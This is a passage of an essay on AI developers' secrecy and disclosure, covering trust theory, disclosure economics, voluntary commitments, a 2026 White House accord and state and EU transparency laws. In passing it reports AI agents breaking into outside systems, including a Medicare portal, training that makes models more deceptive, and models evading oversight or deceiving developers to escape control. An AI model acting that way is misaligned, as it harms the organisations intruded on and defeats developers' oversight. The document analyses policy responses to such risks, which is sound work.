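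### What both sides would publish

The two sides agree more than their conclusions about secrecy suggest. Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques and wants outsiders to be able to supervise a project's plans and goals. Kokotajlo wants outsiders to examine a company's models and safety case, but he doesn't want terrorists to get the weights. Someone who accepts both positions could ask developers to disclose risks, capabilities and safety methods while protecting weights and training recipes. Bostrom would be more hesitant than Kokotajlo about disclosing capabilities, because news of a rival's progress may speed up the race.

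This division works in many cases. For example, a company can announce that its agent broke into a website without explaining how it trained the agent. But some information belongs in both groups.

| Information | Reason to disclose it | Reason to protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | Others can prepare and test their own models | Detailed answers may help attackers, and scores may guide rivals |
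| Safety-test questions | Outsiders can judge whether the test was any good | Later models may learn the answers |
| Safety methods | Other developers can use them | Some also make models more capable |
| Safety case | Outsiders can look for mistakes | It may need to describe the training recipe |
| A model's written reasoning | It may contain signs of deception | Rivals can train on it |
| Details of a break-in | Other organisations can check their own systems | Attackers can use the flaw until someone repairs it |

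Developers can sometimes separate the two parts, as with the verdict and the answers in the earlier biological weapons test, or wait to describe a flaw until its owner has repaired it. This is harder when the training method causes the danger, as with the cheaper method described earlier that makes models more deceptive. A warning specific enough to help other developers avoid the method would also reveal that it is cheaper, and perhaps how to use it.

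## When outsiders must take a company's word

People on both sides of the dispute over secrecy want developers to disclose risks. But the developer usually decides what to disclose, and outsiders often can't check whether its claims are true. They have to judge how much to believe the company and what to infer if it discloses nothing.

### When trust is warranted

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), described trust as accepting vulnerability to ill will that is possible but not expected. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter can't list every decision in advance, so they give the sitter some discretion and count on his goodwill. Baier distinguished this from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours, for example, are said to have relied on his daily walk to set their clocks. If he had stayed in bed one day, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them.

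A customer who gives an AI agent access to her files accepts a vulnerability of this kind, but Services Australia had not accepted one when OpenAI's agent got into its Medicare portal. Many people affected by frontier AI are in the agency's position. Saying that they trust the developers is a little misleading, because they are exposed to what the developers do whether or not they think well of them.

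Baier also proposed a test for existing trust. Roughly, such trust is sound only if it would survive each side learning why the other relies on it. If the public believes a safety promise only because it doesn't know that the company would drop the promise under competitive pressure, that trust fails the test.

Russell Hardin, a political scientist, argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that I have reason to trust you when you have an interest in looking after my interests, usually because you want our relationship to continue. A developer has this incentive to look after large customers, who can leave, but much less incentive to look after someone who has never bought anything from it.

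The incentive to keep a promise also depends on how likely outsiders are to discover that it was broken. Suppose a company saves *G* by breaking a promise and loses *L* if outsiders find out, which happens with probability *p*. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If skipping a round of safety tests saves $50 million and exposure would cost $500 million, such a company runs the tests only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. Secrecy lowers *p*, so a company's promises deserve less confidence where it is most secretive, unless something other than money motivates it.

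In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting people in the matters where they are honest, competent and reliable. She thinks people who worry about declining trust are worrying about the wrong thing, because trusting a liar is as much a mistake as refusing to believe an honest expert.

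O'Neill doubts that transparency alone achieves this. A company can publish a lot that is misleading or that few readers can follow, and people who know everything they write will become public may write more evasively. To place trust well, people need information they can understand and test, and ideally a chance to ask questions. The safety frameworks in which developers explain how they manage severe risks are hard for outsiders to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the research group SaferAI, studies just over 100 pages of them and takes more than 100,000 words to explain its scores. Few members of the public could do this analysis themselves.

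### What silence reveals

Economists have studied what outsiders should conclude when a company says nothing. Suppose developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each developer knows its own score, can prove it at no cost and wants outsiders to think well of it. If everyone stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. Those still silent would then average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would disclose too. This continues until only developers with the worst score have nothing to gain by disclosing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. If it held for frontier AI, nobody would need a disclosure law, because outsiders would assume that any silent developer had the worst score.

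Most developers in the Transparency Index didn't publish risk tests when they released their models. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offers one explanation. In his model, some managers have nothing to disclose, and investors can't distinguish them from managers who are hiding something. The same reasoning applies if some developers can't disclose for another legitimate reason, such as a security risk.

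Let *s* be the share of developers that can't disclose, whatever their safety score. The others hide if their score is below some threshold *t*. The silent group then contains *s* developers with an average score of 1/2, and (1 − *s*)*t* developers with an average of *t*/2. Outsiders can't separate them, so they judge every silent developer by the average of the whole group:

**Average score of the silent = [s/2 + (1 − s)t²/2] / [s + (1 − s)t]**

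A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average must equal *t*. Solving for *t* gives:

**t = √s / (1 + √s)**

If a quarter of developers have a legitimate reason to stay silent, the threshold is 1/3. That quarter stays silent, and so does a third of the remaining three-quarters, another quarter of the total. Half of all developers are silent, twice as many as had a reason. In general, if a share *s* of developers have a legitimate reason, the silent share is √*s*.

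| Developers with a legitimate reason | Score below which the others hide | All silent developers | Share of the silent with no legitimate reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

A rare excuse can thus protect many developers that don't have it. If only one developer in a hundred has a good reason for silence, ten in a hundred stay silent. This hurts the developers with a real excuse. When *s* is a quarter, outsiders rate every silent developer at 1/3, although those with an excuse average 1/2 and those hiding something average 1/6. An honest developer should therefore want someone to confirm its excuse. If an inspector could confirm it without revealing the secret, outsiders would know that the other silent developers were hiding something, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument would apply to them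 again.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) considers disclosure that is costly rather than prohibited. Information that reassures investors may also help rivals. If disclosure costs every developer *c*, measured on the same scale as safety, and scores are spread evenly as before, a developer at the threshold *t* gets *t* − *c* by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These are equal at the threshold, so *t* = 2*c*. If the cost is 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent and the rest disclose. Every developer can truthfully say that disclosure would help its rivals, but only the least safe stay silent for that reason.

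The cost of disclosure also depends on what a company discloses, so under Verrecchia's model a company has much less excuse for withholding the pass-or-fail result of a safety test than for withholding a training recipe.

These models rest on three assumptions that can fail for AI. The first is that the company knows its own score, but OpenAI was slow to discover the Medicare intrusion, and a company that expects to have to disclose bad results may choose not to run the test. The second is that outsiders can verify disclosures, but a developer can announce that its AI model is safe without letting anyone check. The third is that outsiders punish silence, but if customers care mainly about what an AI model can do, a developer loses few sales by saying nothing about risk.

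My version of Dye's model, with its fixed share *s*, also assumes that legitimate excuses are equally common among safe and unsafe developers.

The reverse is more likely, because the reasons for withholding details are strongest when results about weapons are most alarming. If so, silence about such tests is worse news than the table suggests.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reach a similar conclusion about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as those that screen job applicants. They treat the companies behind these systems as agents of the public that may use secrecy for their own ends. They argue that nobody should accept a trade-secret claim at face value, because it may hide bias or bad design. They would start with information that companies can disclose with little burden, such as how often the system is wrong and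 whether its errors fall mainly on one group. If the results were suspicious, the company would have to explain itself and disclose more.

This could work for frontier models too, perhaps starting with how often a model failed to follow its instructions in testing. It would be harder to apply because developers don't agree on what counts as an error.

### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

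The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps promote their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images scored highest, at 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate either.

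Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail could help thieves. This is Dye's problem in practice, since a company with good but confidential security gets the same score as one with none. Still, each of the three indicators on weights was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is possible.

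Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments as much as the companies. The White House created no way to monitor compliance, and many of the commitments were vague. Two scorers working separately agreed on only 76% of the scores. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

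The next large set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 16 companies agreed there to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms: the companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below them.

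Many companies didn't keep their promise to publish a framework, though it was easy to keep and easy for outsiders to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in February 2025, when the frameworks were due, that most of the original 16 companies had not fully met the commitment. Twelve of the 20 companies had published frameworks by the time of METR's count, leaving eight without one. Stelling and colleagues name only six without one, including Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax.

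SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, many of which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the 12 would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. SaferAI had helped to write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

The table compares these scores with those for the White House commitments.

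| | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | Strength of the written safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |

The columns measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that companies do more than they promise. The second column measures only what a framework commits the company to on paper. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, so outsiders can't show that a company has broken its commitment.

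Even a clear commitment may not last. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the document that usually contains them. A draft of its framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking ability, and the final framework, published that August, left them out.

In a more important case, Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. The company had pledged to pause developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said governments had been slow to act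 on AI safety.

The argument has some force, and it resembles Bostrom's point that only a developer with a long lead can stop without being overtaken. But competition was just as foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge. The company now promises to pause mainly when a pause would harm it least, and outsiders can't easily judge how large its lead is. The change also fits poorly with the Seoul commitment, which contains no exception for competitors in the terms quoted above. Anthropic announced the change openly, which counts in favour of its honesty but not of the reliability of its promises. Hardin would probably not have been surprised, since keeping the pledge served the company's interests less than it once had.

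Other developers have similar loopholes. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released, and warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

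- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

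The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments because it assigns the checking to people other than the developers' own engineers. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The auditor reports to the board committee, so unless the company also publishes the findings, the public learns only that an audit took place and has to take the company's word for the results.

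Officials met the signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to announce a process for monitoring whether their models enter other systems in unexpected ways by the same day. They committed to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then.

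The accord sets dates, which makes it easier to check than most earlier promises. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, and the company would struggle to justify refusing to answer by citing trade secrecy. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw enough to reach a sound judgement.

### What the public thinks

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, only 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some. Another 29% had "not so much", and 45% had none. In the same survey, 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The question mentioned this drawback, which makes the result more impressive, but it didn't specify who would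 write or enforce the standards.

*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 October 2026 by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and only 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, and stood at 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. But respondents had the most confidence in independent experts outside government and industry to do the regulating.

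Outsiders have reason to hesitate about trusting the government. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of US adults, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party was better on the issue (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 8 October 2026). About eight in ten still said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

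People's trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively varies widely, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025. In India, 89% had at least some trust, compared with 22% in Greece. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% expressing trust and 47% distrust. The survey predates the break-ins of 2026, so these figures may be out of date.

None of these polls shows whether the companies or governments deserve trust. O'Neill has long been sceptical of such surveys, partly because people tell pollsters that they don't trust a profession and then go on relying on it. Someone may not trust AI executives and still use their products every day. The question also covers all companies and all subjects at once, but well-placed trust might mean believing one developer's test results and doubting another's, or believing a developer about its security but not its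 timetable.

### How distrust of both leads to opposite policies

Two people who distrust AI companies and governments equally can still disagree about nearly everything that should be done. Every remedy requires trusting somebody, so which one each person prefers depends on the kind of abuse they fear most.

| Main fear | Policy it supports | Whom they would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hide dangers to protect their profits | Give officials access to models and test results | Officials |
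| Governments use AI for surveillance or hide bad news | Keep models and company records away from officials | Companies |
| Anyone with exclusive control will abuse it | Publish the methods, and perhaps the weights | Everyone able to run the models |
| Nobody can control the technology yet | Stop or slow development | Whoever enforces the limit |

When a Quinnipiac poll offered Americans four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But a government strong enough to enforce a halt could also exempt its own projects, and people who distrust governments would expect it to.

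People disagree partly about which mistakes they can correct. Voters can remove a government, and customers can leave a company. Neither remedy helps someone harmed by a company she never bought from, or an Australian affected by American policy. A person who thinks elections and courts work well will prefer to risk relying on officials. One who thinks officials can hide their failures behind national security, a problem that confidential reporting also raises, may prefer competing companies, which at least have an interest in exposing one another.

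Distrust can also be a reason to divide power instead of choosing who should have it. Hardin often pointed out that James Madison and the other designers of the US Constitution distrusted government, so they gave each branch the means to restrain the others. The AI equivalent might let officials inspect companies, courts review the officials, and outside experts publish their disagreements with both. Navigator's respondents seem to want something like this when they favour independent experts. But experts have no power to enter a company or stop a release, so somebody the public distrusts would have to appoint them, pay them or let them in.

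## Disclosure laws and their trade-secret exemptions

Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers publish some of what they know about their models' risks. The European Union's AI Act also requires disclosures. These laws reduce how much outsiders must rely on company promises, but they all protect trade secrets. How much a developer can still hide depends on the wording of that protection and on who can challenge it.

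In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The state then passed a less strict bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

### One test report under SB 53

In the earlier example, a developer's unreleased model is worryingly good at helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. Suppose the testers write a 50-page report on this result, including the model's answers and the training method that may have caused the ability.

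California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law.

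When the developer releases the model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the listed causes, so the test in this example counts as an assessment of catastrophic risk.

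But the 50-page report can stay in the company's files, because the law requires only a summary, which the developer writes. The developer might satisfy this with one sentence saying that the model passed a danger threshold and now has extra safeguards. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Within that limit, the developer can leave information out of the summary without justification, because omissions don't count as redactions. Summarizing may therefore let developers withhold more than the trade-secret exemption does.

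If the developer puts sensitive details in a published document, it may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. For example, it could remove the model's answers to protect public safety and the training method to protect a trade secret. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

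SB 53 has no procedure for challenging a redaction. The attorney general could argue in court that a redaction was unnecessary and the document therefore failed to comply. The attorney general could presumably also demand the original during an investigation. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, so a researcher who suspects a company is hiding something can only complain.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. In the earlier example, a company saved $50 million by skipping a round of safety tests. If its framework had promised those tests, a single maximum fine would equal only a fiftieth of the savings, even if the violation were certain to be discovered. Most of the deterrence would have to come from the damage to the company's reputation.

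A developer that never releases a model doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the public may never learn about the assessments.

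The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The one other category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal probably wouldn't have qualified unless it fell into that category.

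### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a study that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, appeared in November, about a year after SB 53 passed. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate too early but leave people exposed if they wait for evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. According to the study, previously hypothetical risks were documented over the same year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

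The study calls SB 53 a critical first step, but it mainly offers guidance to the officials who must carry out the law and does not audit the companies. It discusses which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. These gaps are large because the law is meant to generate evidence.

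Some of the study's contributors had a stake in the subject or have since acquired one. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 California report, now works at Anthropic. Another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The study's favourable view of the approach comes partly from people who designed it, though that doesn't make the study wrong.

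In February 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required, which would have violated SB 53. OpenAI treated the programming model as high-risk for hacking. It replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. The Midas Project could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its classification of the model, but the group had no right to see internal records that might have settled the matter.

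Better evidence may come in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly reports on the incidents it has reviewed. The information will be anonymous and aggregated, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law was originally stricter than California's but was later amended to resemble it more closely. The legislature replaced the original text with the version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Under the new version, a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its redaction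 rules use nearly the same wording as those in California's SB 53.

The same is true of the rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315. But Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. The auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, while the state gets the audit report only after the developer has redacted it. The act exempts any unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public-records requests, although it gives the state no right to obtain one. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* says that late amendments on protecting proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

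The EU's AI Act draws a sharper line between what regulators and the public can see. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation on its training and testing, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The public gets only a summary of the training content. The Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, calls for developers to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Developers can describe private datasets in much more general terms. Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive and to request only the information they strictly need.

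| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; summaries of risk tests for each new model | The same, with a framework that explains its points "in detail" | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content |
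| How the law protects trade secrets | Developer may redact them | Developer may redact them | Developer may redact them | Summary may stay general; officials must keep what they receive confidential |
| Duties when redacting | Describe and justify; keep the original for five years | The same | The same, and keep the audit report longer | No equivalent rule for the summary |
| Who may see more than the public | Redaction rules name nobody | Redaction rules name nobody | The auditor | AI Office and national authorities |
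| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

European officials can learn far more about training than American ones, but the AI Act itself doesn't require developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice agree to publish summaries of their safety documents where this is needed to deal with a serious risk, but they may remove sensitive commercial information. An American may therefore learn more about a model's dangers from SB 53 than from the AI Act, while someone whose writing was used in training should learn more from the European summary of training data. However, Blankvoort and colleagues found that several of the largest developers had not published one.

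### Hattingh's objections

Before any governor had signed one of the state laws, Hattingh (2025) criticized their trade-secret exemptions in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, which examined bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. He accepted that developers have valuable secrets that the law should protect, but thought the bills always put secrecy ahead of the public's interest in knowing about catastrophic risks.

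His first objection is that a developer can lawfully withhold facts that matter for safety. Suppose it invents a very efficient safety test that a rival could copy after hearing the basic idea. The developer could redact the whole procedure, and nobody outside could judge whether the test was any good. A developer may also redact information that only arguably qualifies as a trade secret, and its claim stands until somebody sues.

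His second objection is that if legislators promise now that trade secrets are always safe from disclosure, companies may come to rely on that promise. A court could then treat a stricter later law as taking their property.

The enacted laws resolve neither objection, and on one point they are weaker than the bills. According to Hattingh, every bill except California's let the attorney general ask for the unredacted safety document. The redaction rules in New York's final law contain no such right, and in Illinois even the audit report reaches the state with redactions. The earlier text of New York's law, in New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, already allowed redactions to protect trade secrets. New York could perhaps restore some access by regulation, since the final law lets a new state office make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes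 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

One of Hattingh's two proposed remedies is a public-interest exception. It would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The developer could still withhold the information for another reason, such as public safety. In the earlier example of a cheap training method that makes models more deceptive, SB 53 lets the developer redact the method as a trade secret. Under Hattingh's exception, the developer could do so only if it showed that the public could understand the danger without knowing the method.

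His other remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer could then defend the secret or suggest another way to inform the public. Federal law on hazardous chemicals already makes companies justify their secrecy claims and lets members of the public petition for review.

Developers have mostly opposed such laws through trade associations. A California State Assembly analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill is amended. A developer could reply to Hattingh that an official can later reverse a decision to allow a redaction, but can't take a method back from rivals once it has been published. A developer also can't know in advance what the public will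 need to be "reasonably" informed, so it may invest less in methods it might have to reveal, or write less about them.

The hearing before publication would prevent some of these mistakes, and Hattingh suggests the law could explicitly exempt model weights. But his public-interest test is vague, and officials would have to apply it to technical claims that few of them can judge.

The procedure for contesting redactions seems easier to defend, because an official can examine the original in confidence. It would also have someone confirm which developers have a good excuse, as Dye's model of silence requires. But Hattingh thinks the public-interest exception matters more, because companies would know from the start that their secrets are not always safe.

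Neither remedy would fix the problem with summaries. Hattingh's proposals apply to what a developer redacts, and he says developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include. A state that adopted both would probably also need to require published summaries to contain certain facts, such as the scores and the threshold the developer compared them with.

### When forced disclosure takes property

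The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Anyone who wanted to sell a pesticide had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data. Monsanto, which said it had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data, sued over a law that let the EPA publish some of it.

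The Court held that a trade secret can be property, and that publishing it can destroy its value because the owner can no longer keep others from using it. Whether disclosure was a taking depended mainly on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, which depended on when it had submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Would publication be a taking? |
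|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No clear promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The EPA could publish health and safety data | No |

After 1978 Monsanto knew the conditions and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell. The law survived, although Hattingh writes that the Court struck down part of it. The Court said that a company whose secrets the government had taken could claim compensation, not that it could stop publication.

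The Court also said in a footnote that if published data show a product is harmful and customers stop buying it, the company loses money but does not lose the advantage over competitors that makes a trade secret valuable. By this reasoning, a developer could not claim compensation merely because the public learned that its model had failed a safety test. It would have a better claim if the published results showed rivals how to build a similar model.

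*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) was more favourable to companies. Massachusetts required tobacco manufacturers to give the state a list of each brand's added ingredients, in order of weight, and planned to publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". A federal appeals court blocked the plan. Nobody had explicitly promised the companies secrecy, but Hattingh explains that the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from the long American tradition of letting them keep their ingredients secret. The ruling binds federal courts only in Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico, so courts in California, New York and Illinois don't have to follow it.

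These two cases show why Hattingh worries about the present laws. SB 53 expressly lets developers redact trade secrets, which resembles the promise Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978. If California amended the law in 2030 to make companies publish the unredacted originals they had kept, a developer could argue that it wrote those documents relying on the exemption, and it would have a fairly strong case.

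The concern is weaker for documents that developers write after the law changes, because they would know the new conditions, as Monsanto did after 1978. Training methods also become outdated quickly, so a five-year-old secret may be worth little by the time a court values it. Hattingh's argument depends on courts extending existing expectations of secrecy into the future, as *Philip Morris* suggests they might once a tradition of secrecy has formed.

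A state could also describe disclosure as a condition of receiving some benefit, such as protection from lawsuits. Permission to sell in the state would less clearly count as a benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government can exchange for property, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like raisins or dangerous pesticides.

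### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

A California law on training data, AB 2013, has already led to litigation over this question. The law covers generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022. From January 2026, their developers must post a general summary of the training data, including its sources or owners, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how they cleaned it. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets.

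xAI sued in December 2025, a few days before the deadline. It claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague for a company to know how much to reveal. xAI argued that a list of its sources would show rivals which data are worth acquiring, and that its methods of cleaning data were secret too.

In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too generally. For example, it had not shown that it used data its competitors lacked or cleaned the data in an unusual way. The ruling did not finally decide the case, so xAI could still try to prove that the law would expose particular secrets. It would have to describe them to the court, though courts can hear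 such evidence in confidence.

xAI's takings claim looks strongest for data it collected before Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, because companies that acquired data afterwards knew about the coming duty. But California had never promised to keep earlier training data secret, so under *Monsanto* even that claim is uncertain. xAI could answer that pesticides were already heavily regulated before 1972, which was part of the Court's reason for finding no expectation of secrecy, while AI was hardly regulated at all when xAI started in 2023. *Philip Morris* would help it more, if a Californian court chose to follow it.

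To comply, OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements that describe broad categories of training data, such as public web pages, licensed material, and contributions from users and contractors, rather than listing every dataset. If such statements satisfy the law, xAI's fears about its secrets are exaggerated, and the public learns very little from the law. The attorney general or a court could require more detail, which would make xAI's takings claim more serious.

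### Federal law and the fight over state laws

No federal law fills the gaps in the state laws. In September 2026 CNA reported that developers had no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour, deception or alarming new abilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. A publicly traded company must, however, disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that mislead people about the safety of their products. These rules would not necessarily apply to a developer that discovers in testing that its model can help build a weapon.

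Members of Congress have proposed to change this. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, which its sponsor called a way to "catch it early". It would have covered much of what happened in the summer of 2026, including intrusions in which nobody was hurt. Another proposal would let the secretary of commerce ask companies for evidence that they are taking reasonable precautions.

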